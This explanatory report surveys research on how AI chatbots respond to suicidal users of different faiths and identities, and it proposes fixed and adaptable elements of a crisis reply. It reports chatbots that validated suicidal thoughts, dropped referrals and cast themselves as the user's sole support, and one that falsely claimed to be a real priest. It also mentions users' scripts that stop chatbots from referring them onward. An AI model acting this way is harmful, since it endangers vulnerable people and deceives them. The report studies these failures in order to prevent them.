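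Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, producing about 251,000 replies. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash and four smaller ones that anyone can download, including MedGemma, which Google built for medical uses. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged most aspects of the replies.

The added sentence made very little difference to safety. Within each model, the rates of recognising suicide risk and providing a crisis resource differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. No model refused more often when the writer had a marginalised identity. The choice of model mattered far more. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about 50% of its replies, and Gemini in 96% to 98%. MedGemma is a medical model, but 48% to 61% of its replies had at least one problem from a checklist of 29 problems, compared with 11% to 15% of Gemini's.

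The models' explanations of the writer's distress changed more. Goel and colleagues looked for distress attribution, in which a reply presents the writer's identity as a cause of their distress when the writer hasn't said it is. One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent. One model mentioned the stress of "financial worries" when this writer was White, but the stress of "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant. Another writer's only close friend had died, and nobody had noticed how the writer felt. When this writer was Black, the model added that people often expect Black people to be the strong or happy ones in a group.

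The table gives average rates across the six models for some of the identities. An identity-specific resource is a service for a particular group, such as the Trevor Project for LGBTQ+ young people.

| Added sentence | Distress attributed to identity, suicidal posts | Distress attributed to identity, other distressed posts | Identity-specific resource, suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
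| I'm Christian | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| I'm Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| I'm gay | 1.6% | 4.5% | 18.9% |
| I'm Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| I'm trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 19.0% |
| I'm an immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 0.8% |

These suicidal posts come from a Reddit support forum. On a second collection of posts about self-harm, Gemini attributed immigrants' distress to their being immigrants in 34% of 500 replies. Immigrants were the most likely to have their troubles explained by their identity and among the least likely to be told about a service meant for them. The rates were higher for people who weren't suicidal, perhaps because replies to suicidal people focus more on safety and less on explaining what is wrong.

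The results for religion are partly reassuring, since no model attributed Muslim writers' distress to their faith in more than 1.6% of replies. On the suicidal posts from Reddit, the judge flagged about a dozen of nearly 4,000 such replies, too few to distinguish from ordinary errors and fewer than the roughly 25 it flagged when the writer disclosed no identity. But the models were far more likely to mention a service for the writer's own group to Muslims than to Christians. They may treat Christians as the default users of general services, or they may have information about fewer crisis services aimed at Christians.

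An unexpected referral could help a Muslim who has avoided secular services, or worry one who fears that someone from their mosque will answer. The models had only two words to judge from, and a few replies to "I'm Christian" mistook "Christian" for the writer's name.

The judge may have missed some cases. One author checked 25 replies that it had flagged and agreed with 24, and found no distress attribution in 25 that it hadn't flagged. But if 10% of the unflagged replies did contain one, a sample of 25 would still have about a 7% chance of including none. The true rates could therefore be well above those in the table. The differences between identities are more reliable, provided the judge missed attributions about equally often in each group.

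The model's guesses were also sometimes reasonable. Somebody who says "I'm an immigrant" and then describes money troubles may well mean that the two are connected, and a human volunteer might assume the same. Goel and colleagues point out that an unsupported explanation isn't necessarily false, and that a correct one might make the person feel understood. They didn't ask users how such replies felt or compare the models with human counsellors. Still, a wrong guess can clearly harm someone who is suicidal, because they may conclude that nobody is listening and stop replying. The Cultural Formulation Interview avoids guessing by asking for the person's own explanation.

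### What better instructions changed

The results so far come from a simple prompt that asked the model to be helpful and empathetic. Goel and colleagues also tested instructions they had developed with a clinician, which told the model to first sort each post into one of three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model had to reply in under about 150 words. It had to express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency advice and the 988 number, and encourage the person to contact someone they trust. It had to end by asking whether the person was safe and could reach one of these supports, and it was not to offer coping exercises or other advice.

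With these instructions, the models provided crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. The share of replies with a problem on the checklist fell to between 1% and 5%. Refusals also became rarer, with Llama's falling from about 14% to almost none on the Reddit suicidal posts, for example. When users disclosed a marginalised identity, the share of replies that attributed their distress to it fell to 0.3% on those posts and 0.8% on the second collection. The instructions never mentioned identity, so giving the models a clear task and little space may have been enough to stop most of their speculation.

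Along with this improvement, the models engaged less with people's identities in general. A gay teenager would be less likely to read an unfounded remark about shame, but also less likely to hear about the Trevor Project. Part of the fall in problems may also reflect how little the models wrote, since short replies with fixed contents leave less room for the problems on a checklist. Kaveladze and colleagues worry that this kind of scripted reply will feel like a dismissal, but the experiment couldn't test that because it ended after one reply.

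The study also can't show how models treat religious crises. Its only religious labels were Muslim and Christian, and the researchers had removed every post in which religion was part of the story. Someone who writes that God has gone quiet has already connected her faith with her distress, so a reply that explored the connection would be responding to something she raised. The small models matter less to most users, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is recent and had one of the two highest rates of distress attribution, so newer models may still have this problem.

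### Religion and identity in other advice

At least one earlier model showed a strong bias against Muslims. In *Persistent anti-Muslim bias in large language models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) asked GPT-3 to continue a sentence about two Muslims walking into a building, and 66 of 100 continuations involved violence. Violence was much less common when the sentence named other religious groups. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that newer models seldom connect Islam with a user's troubles, although comforting a distressed person is a very different task from completing a sentence.

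Models can also stereotype what believers feel. *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested which emotions models attribute to members of different religions in various situations. The models gave more varied answers for the major religions of the United States and Europe, and stereotyped ones for Hindus and Buddhists. They often refused to answer for Jews and Muslims. In a crisis, a model with these stereotypes might respond to a suicidal Buddhist as if she were calm when she is frightened.

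These failures are different from leaving religion out, which *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* found to be common in everyday ethical advice. A model could make both mistakes with the same person, first ignoring the faith she mentioned and then, when she insists it matters, answering with a stereotype.

For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar et al., 2025), trained peer counsellors held sessions with models, and clinical psychologists then reviewed simulated chats. The study identified 15 ethical risks, including cultural and religious bias, advice that ignored a person's background, and poor handling of crises. The list shows that these problems occur, but not how often.

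AI models' health advice can change greatly with the patient's identity. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases and varied only how the patient was described. For some LGBTQ+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six or seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. This is closely related to distress attribution, because in both cases the model treats identity as evidence about a person's mental state.

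Research on LGBTQ+ users suggests that chatbot replies can be safe without showing an understanding of the user. Goel and colleagues describe an experiment by Callihoo and colleagues (2026) in which models gave similarly complete and supportive answers whether or not the user disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity. After a disclosure, though, the replies contained more unsupported assumptions and sometimes stereotyped reasoning. Ma and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others who had used chatbots for support, and found that the replies were prompt but often showed a poor grasp of problems specific to LGBTQ+ people.

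In an older study, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's replies to mental health posts were 2% to 15% less empathetic when the writer seemed to be Black, and 5% to 17% less when the writer seemed to be Asian. Goel and colleagues suggest that such gaps may have narrowed as safety training improved. They also warn that under some measures of empathy, replies score higher for interpreting a person's experience. A reply that blames a Black writer's loneliness on other people's expectations of Black people could therefore score as more empathetic, even if the writer was lonely because a friend had died.

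Correcting a model's assumption about a user's identity doesn't always work. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that models infer who a user is from stereotypical cues in the conversation, and that for some groups the inference persists even after the user states a different identity. Someone who has left a religion but still uses its greetings could say so and still get replies written for a believer.

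### How well models handle crises in general

A model that treats every group alike may still treat them all badly, so these comparisons mean little unless we know roughly how well models respond overall. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. As with OpenAI's psychosis results, an automated grader applied the company's own rules. OpenAI didn't report whether the rate varied with users' beliefs.

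In independent tests, models respond best to explicit statements. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) defined six categories of mental health crisis and tested three models. The models were generally reliable when the user described the crisis openly. They did worse with indirect or ambiguous signs, and they often relied on stock replies and failed to adapt to the user's situation. A small but worrying share of replies were inappropriate or harmful.

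This weakness is likely to matter more for some users than for others. People whose religion or family condemns suicide may be more likely to hint at it than to mention it outright. The suicidal posts in Goel and colleagues' experiment were clear enough for an automated screen to detect suicidal thoughts or behaviour twice, so equal treatment on those posts does not guarantee equal treatment for people who only hint.

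Models also had trouble with intermediate levels of risk. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated the questions for risk. ChatGPT and Claude answered all the questions rated very low in risk and none of those rated very high, but the chatbots didn't distinguish meaningfully among the levels in between. The tested versions are now old, and companies have changed their models since.

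Experts don't always agree on what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score the same replies using the same guide. Their scores agreed poorly and differed most on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities. One approach was to put safety first, another was to put keeping the person engaged first, and a third was to give more weight to culture.

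Three people can't represent a profession, but this disagreement resembles the debate over adaptation. If a company trains its model on the average of such scores, it may end up with a compromise that none of the three would have chosen. Separate scores for whether a reply covered the safety steps and whether it suited the person would be more informative.

### Chatbots that speak for a faith

Some people bring a crisis to a chatbot already built around their religion. Bible Chat, a Christian app, had more than 30 million downloads by September 2025, according to The New York Times. In Text With Jesus, users exchange messages with AI versions of Jesus and other biblical figures. Other chatbots are based on the Qur'an or the Bhagavad Gita.

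A few faith-branded chatbots have made false or dangerous statements. In 2024, the group Catholic Answers released a chatbot called Father Justin, shown wearing a priest's collar. It told users it was a real priest and offered absolution. Within days, the group changed the character to a layman named Justin. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that several chatbots speaking as the Hindu god Krishna had condoned killing as a matter of duty. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of how faith-branded chatbots respond to suicidal users.

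Religious chatbots might give better or worse replies than general assistants. Users have chosen the religion themselves, so the app has less to guess, and an app run by a church could have local clergy ready to call back. But a message that seems to come from Jesus may influence a user far more than the same message from a general assistant. If a suicidal man asks whether God would forgive him, a character who claims to be Jesus would find it hard to leave the question open, as a general assistant can, because Jesus would be expected to know the answer.

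The root rule on self-harm should still apply when such an app runs on an OpenAI model, and an app that builds a continuing relationship with users could also fall under the California and New York laws. An app that uses a freely available model has no such rule unless its makers add one. One of the four freely available models in Goel and colleagues' experiment recognised suicide risk in only about half of its replies.

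## What should change from user to user, and what should never change?

Nobody has tested an adapted crisis reply against an equally good standard one, so developers have to decide what to adapt partly by argument. Some people would give every user the same protocol, some would let the user decide what help to accept, and others would keep a few elements fixed and adapt the rest. The third approach is the most convincing, but it requires a way to tell which elements should stay fixed.

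### One protocol for everyone

A company can thoroughly test one set of replies, but not every combination of belief, culture and crisis. Models also treat users unevenly without anyone intending it. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the model it tested responded differently depending on which risk factors users mentioned, and seemed to withdraw from users as they disclosed more.

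According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), assistants that remember earlier conversations may mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one because of what they know about the user. For example, an assistant that remembers that a user is a hospital chaplain might answer a question about suicide that it would refuse from a stranger.

A protocol that users can't switch off also protects them from instructions they give in their worst moments. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a suicide prevention researcher who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside describes suicidal people sharing scripts for making a chatbot act as a personal therapist that never refers them to anyone else. She wants strict limits that hold every time, but would match the response to how urgent the danger is.

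Consistency between companies may also matter, since a person could try several chatbots in one night. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that developers are solving the same problems separately, and that working together would make safety more standardised across products.

People may ignore a protocol that is the same for everyone. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies from an AI. Those who received them more often also reported more bad outcomes (*r* = 0.37), a link almost as strong as the one for sycophancy (0.39), though people who were already doing badly may have noticed such replies more. Still, a stock reply is not necessarily the safe choice just because it contains nothing dangerous.

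### Letting the user lead

Kaveladze and colleagues reject scripted hotline referrals because a user may have had a bad experience with the service or be unable to afford the care it leads to. They model assistants on community helpers, who look for the people and places that a troubled person would turn to anyway. An assistant could likewise ask about the danger, stay supportive during a referral and explore culturally familiar routes to help. It could also help the user practise calling a crisis line.

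Ajmani and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. They surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. After the conversation, 60% of the users did something known to help in a crisis: 22% used a coping skill, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. None of them called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One user became frustrated by the repeated advice and went to sleep.

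Ajmani and colleagues therefore propose "bridge conversations", in which the assistant helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. They note that this may not suit someone who needs emergency help at once. Their survey had no comparison group, and only four of the 53 users said active suicidal thoughts had led them to the chatbot, so the survey can't show that helplines are useless to people in immediate danger.

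The best argument for letting users lead is that they know things the assistant can't. Some have problems that a standard referral would not solve. One of Ajmani's respondents was in distress over being LGBTQ+ but had not come out to their family and lived in a homophobic area. A participant in Varadarajan's survey feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

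But if an assistant stops recommending whatever the user refuses, it may become their only support. Nepal and colleagues had a simulated suicidal user turn down outside help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. The chatbots that stopped sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (*ρ* = −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking).

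Kaveladze and colleagues criticize scripted replies, but they would still keep some things the same for every user. They want assistants to explain that human support is more reliable, and to recommend emergency care when it is appropriate even if the user pushes back.

### Fixed elements with adaptation around them

Adapting a crisis response to a user's worldview might weaken its safety steps. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) partly tests this by giving 14 models 120 scenarios about Christian belief and pastoral care, some involving self-harm or abuse. AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 100 on whether they recommended pastoral, clinical, legal or emergency help when the person needed it.

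| Instructions to the model | Average score for recommending help |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9 |
| General guidance, including when to send people to outside help | 96.7 |
| The same guidance, plus the user's religious tradition or preferences | 95.0 |
| All of the above, plus a request to compare Christian perspectives | 92.8 |

Adding the user's tradition lowered scores by at most a point or two, which is close to the margin of error. Asking for a comparison of perspectives lowered them more, perhaps because it drew attention away from the danger. Chao didn't test the tradition without the guidance, so we can't tell from the study how risky adaptation would be on its own. The study also covers only Christianity, and people from these traditions haven't yet checked the AI judges' scores.

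### A test for what stays fixed

Part of a crisis response should be the same for every user if leaving it out could lead to a death, its value doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, and a user in crisis may be unable to judge well whether to go without it.

The last condition is the most controversial because it overrides what someone says they want. Whiteside describes suicidal crisis as a kind of tunnel vision, in which people fix on escaping their pain and find it hard to remember getting through earlier crises. They often don't realise that the urge may weaken within hours. This might explain why people at higher risk in Varadarajan's survey were less interested in crisis resources. But some of them may have used those resources before and had good reason to dislike them. The condition therefore justifies asking a question or offering help, which is a small imposition on the user, but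 not forcing someone to accept help.

The table applies the test to eight candidates.

| Element | Could leaving it out cost a life? | Does its value depend on belief? | Why might a user be poorly placed to waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice signs of risk | Yes, because every other step depends on it | No, though people express risk differently | They may not see how much danger they are in |
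| Ask directly about suicide | Yes, if the person only hints at it | No | Shame may keep them from raising it |
| Give no information about methods and no encouragement | Yes, directly | No | The crisis itself may be driving the request |
| Offer a route to a live person | Yes, because an assistant can't come to them | No, though the right person varies | They may feel like a burden |
| Help make the surroundings safer | Yes, because an impulse may pass | No | They may not expect the impulse to return |
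| Never agree that death is deserved or divinely wanted | Yes, because it may remove a reason to live | No, since atheists can also feel they deserve to die | Guilt or psychosis can make it feel certain |
| Never pose as clergy or a divine voice | Yes, if the person obeys it | Partly, since believers are more likely to obey | They may be unable to question its authority |
| Never hide effective treatment | Yes, if an illness goes untreated | No, since anyone can decline treatment | They can't weigh an option they don't know about |

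The assistant should look for signs of risk in every user, but noticing them takes some knowledge of how different people talk. *TherapyProbe* (2026) lists "I'm ready to go home" among the phrases that chatbots may miss. Some Christians use "going home" to mean going to heaven, though a tired nurse may just mean the end of a shift. The assistant should ask what the person means but shouldn't adopt the phrase, which Whiteside counts as language that romanticises suicide.

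Chatbots don't always respond adequately, even when users state suicidal thoughts plainly. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people harmed while using chatbots, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts. The rate is probably higher for ordinary users.

Getting one element of a crisis response right doesn't make up for getting another wrong. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a conversation where Grok 4.3 gave a simulated suicidal teenager crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. A check for a phone number alone would have passed that reply.

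Religious language can hide the same mistake. In one simulation by Aquilina and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B treated self-harm as meaningful once it was part of a delusion. An assistant can take someone's faith seriously without ever agreeing that God wants them to die.

The rule against posing as clergy or a divine voice fits the test least well, because an atheist is unlikely to obey a chatbot that claims to be Jesus. But many believers dislike the practice too. In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), participants worried more about an AI that made a deity speak or give guidance than about one that only depicted the deity. One said a chatbot can't know a devotee in the way that makes spiritual advice legitimate. The rule also restricts an assistant very little, since it can still quote the Bhagavad Gita without speaking as Krishna.

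Many common features of crisis replies fail the test for what should never change. Breathing exercises help some people, but leaving them out is unlikely to lead to a death. A psalm's value depends on the user's beliefs. No particular helpline passes either, because the user needs a trained person to answer, whichever line that is. OpenAI directs ChatGPT users to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere, so the referral stays the same while the helpline varies by country.

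### What may vary, and how to begin

Everything outside the fixed elements can change if it helps the person:

- The language can change, including the word someone uses for their distress and how gently the assistant leads up to the question about suicide.
- Hope can come from God, a grandchild, a political cause or a dog that needs feeding in the morning.
- The person to contact might be a sister, an imam, a sponsor from a recovery group or a neighbour.
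- Examples can come from the person's own week. An exercise in planning one small activity could mean evening prayers or a swim.
- Religion can be central to the conversation or never come up.

A simple rule for where to begin is to follow what the user has said, ask before going further, and not infer beliefs from a name, an accent or a census figure. For example, the assistant can ask the woman who said that God had gone quiet about that silence, but it should not yet offer a prayer or suggest a priest.

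Most of the child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) wanted chatbots to ask young people for context before answering, instead of relying on assumptions. Some also warned that the same response can be harmful in one culture and helpful in another. That is a reason to adapt to a user's culture, but to ask about it first, because a wrong guess can do the same damage as ignoring it.

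### One message from three people

Suppose three adults in the United States each write to an AI assistant, "I can't keep doing this. Everyone would be better off without me." Each has told the assistant about their life earlier in their conversations. The first is a practising Catholic who hasn't been able to pray since her mother died. The second is a Muslim student who has failed his exams and is afraid of bringing shame on his family. The third left a strict religion last year, and her parents stopped speaking to her. The sentences in bold are identical in all three replies.

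To the Catholic:

> **I'm sorry you're in so much pain.** You said you haven't been able to pray since your mother died, and that sounds lonely. **Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on that tonight, please call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained counsellor. I'm an AI, so I can't come to you, but I can help you work out who could. Is there someone you'd feel safe having with you tonight?** It could be someone from your parish or outside it.

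To the student:

> **I'm sorry you're in so much pain.** You said you're afraid of what your results will mean for your family, and that's a lot to keep to yourself. **Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on that tonight, please call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained counsellor. I'm an AI, so I can't come to you, but I can help you work out who could. Is there someone you'd feel safe having with you tonight?** It doesn't have to be a relative.

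To the woman who left her religion:

> **I'm sorry you're in so much pain.** You said your parents stopped speaking to you when you left, and that's a lot to lose. **Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on that tonight, please call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained counsellor. I'm an AI, so I can't come to you, but I can help you work out who could. Is there someone you'd feel safe having with you tonight?** It could be someone you've met since you left.

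Only two of the eight sentences change from user to user, and those two use only what the person has said. The student's reply doesn't mention Islam, because he talked about his family, not God. The Catholic woman's reply doesn't mention that suicide is a sin, which she already knows. The third reply doesn't criticise the religion the woman left or suggest that she make peace with her parents.

Some evidence supports acknowledging the person before giving standard crisis resources. When Varadarajan's participants ranked possible replies to a suicidal disclosure, they most preferred the one that followed this order. They were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

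Suppose all three answer that they are thinking about suicide but don't expect to act tonight. The next reply can again be mostly the same. The assistant thanks them for saying so and asks, "Is there anything near you that you've thought of using? You don't need to tell me what it is." If there is, it asks whether someone could take it away or whether the user could spend the night somewhere else. Then it asks what has kept them going until now.

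From here the conversations differ. The Catholic might mention her grandson's First Communion, and the assistant could ask whether she would like to talk to the priest who buried her mother. The student might say that his younger sister needs him. He may want help finding a university counsellor and want to know what the counsellor would tell his parents. The third might name a friend from work whom she doesn't want to bother. The assistant could help her write a message that any of the three could send: "I'm having a very bad night. Could you come over, or stay on the phone with me?"

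### When someone objects to a fixed element

A man writes, "No hotlines. Just give me scripture." The assistant can do much of what he asks. It can ask which passages have steadied him before, since one chosen at random might make him feel condemned. It should be careful about leading him in prayer, because some believers don't want a machine involved. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one participant worried that debating with an AI could put the AI between the user and God.

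The assistant should still give him the crisis number once and ask what puts him off using it. If he dreads speaking aloud, he could text. If he thinks that asking for help shows a lack of faith, he might accept it from someone at his church who could sit with him while he calls. Repeating the number in every message would probably achieve less than continuing to ask whether he is safe. Nepal and colleagues found that a model can keep recommending outside help without continuing to ask about safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both recommended outside help persistently, but after the simulated user changed the subject, Gemini asked about safety in 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

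Nobody knows how often an assistant should return to a referral that a user has refused. A reasonable approach is to raise it again if the danger grows or the user is about to leave the conversation. If the user says they are going to act, the assistant should urge them to get emergency help, whatever they asked for earlier.

Another user won't call anyone because she fears the police. Her fear may be well founded, since Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. In Varadarajan's survey, 21.3% of participants had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional.

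An assistant should not reassure her with a promise it can't keep. It can explain when 988 counsellors may send emergency services without consent. It can mention a peer-run line that won't send them without consent, such as Trans Lifeline if she is transgender, or help her find a friend who could take her to hospital. She may also wonder whether the chatbot's developer will report her. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major developer that passed self-harm cases to the police in early 2026, but policies change, so the assistant shouldn't guarantee that she won't be reported. If an attempt is already under way, the assistant still has to urge her to call an ambulance, because she could die before slower help arrives.

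Sometimes the people a user would normally turn to are the source of the harm. One of Chao's examples is a person whose spouse cites their church's teaching on submission as a reason to stay in a situation that feels unsafe. The assistant can tell her that she deserves to be safe without settling what the Bible teaches about marriage. It can ask whether she is in danger now and offer a domestic violence service alongside the crisis line. It should also ask whether anyone else can read her messages.

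OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company designs its systems to connect people with someone they trust when needed. The user has to choose that person. Varadarajan and colleagues warn that a chatbot should not assume a relationship is safe, promise how someone will respond or treat reluctance as the user's failure. A chatbot also should not assume that all clergy are dangerous because one was. A woman whose pastor sent her back to a violent husband may still want to talk to a chaplain who has never met either of them.

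Someone might also object that suicide can be rational. This is a serious position with a long history, and Stoic philosophers such as Seneca defended a version of it. A student who wants to discuss Seneca and shows no sign of distress doesn't need a crisis response. But if the student says, "I've thought it through, and it's the rational choice for me," the assistant should ask about suicide and offer help as it would for anyone.

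The student could object that this is paternalistic because it treats a considered view as a symptom. The assistant can partly answer this by not claiming that suicide is always irrational. It can say that they don't have to settle the question tonight, and that it is worried about what might happen before the morning. Depression can make a conclusion feel carefully reasoned, and neither of them can rule that out from one conversation. Even countries that allow assisted dying don't rely on a single conversation. Canada requires two independent assessments, and at least 90 days of assessment if the person's natural death isn't reasonably foreseeable. If the student is right, the fixed elements only add a few unwelcome questions, but leaving them out could lead to a death if the student is wrong. Someone with a terminal illness may also need to talk frankly with a doctor about pain relief and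 what the law allows, and the assistant can help them prepare for that conversation.

The last objection comes from an operator. Suppose a church instructs the model in its support app never to refer users to secular services. The church could reasonably argue that its members chose a Christian app and may stop using one that keeps sending them elsewhere. It can put its own counsellors first, and could even make a Christian crisis line the main referral as long as trained people answer it at all hours, because the test doesn't require the live person to be secular.

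But the church shouldn't be able to hide the general crisis line or effective treatment. A teenager who has secretly stopped believing didn't agree to the restriction and may not know it exists. An operator should therefore be able to add or reorder referrals, but not remove those a user may need to stay alive.

OpenAI's rules only partly guarantee this. The October 2025 Model Spec only encourages outside developers to follow the limits on personalisation that OpenAI sets for its own products, so the church might be able to remove the secular crisis line for someone who is suicidal but not in imminent danger. By the test above, that gives the church too much discretion.

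### Keeping beliefs private

An assistant that remembers what people believe can spare them from explaining it again during a crisis. One participant in Varadarajan's survey said ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, which made them feel worse. But a record that someone is suicidal, has left Islam or is secretly gay could do great harm if a parent or an employer saw it. In some countries, leaving a religion or attempting suicide is a crime.

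The law doesn't always protect such information. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records. Ajmani and colleagues want companies to collect as little as possible from crisis conversations, never train models on them, restrict sharing and let users control what the company keeps. They acknowledge that a bridge conversation may require more personal information than a stock referral does.

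A company could store warning signs separately from beliefs, much as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. A note that a user is Catholic helps only with the parts of a response that may vary between users, so the assistant can wait for her to mention her faith again. If the company does store beliefs, it should ask first and let users see, correct and delete the record.

Even with a user's permission, the assistant should be careful about how it uses a stored belief. Opening a reply with "I know your faith matters to you" may reveal her faith to someone reading over her shoulder, or remind her of a faith she has since lost. The assistant can instead ask, "Is there anything about your life or beliefs that you'd like me to keep in mind?", which reveals nothing and lets her decide what to share.
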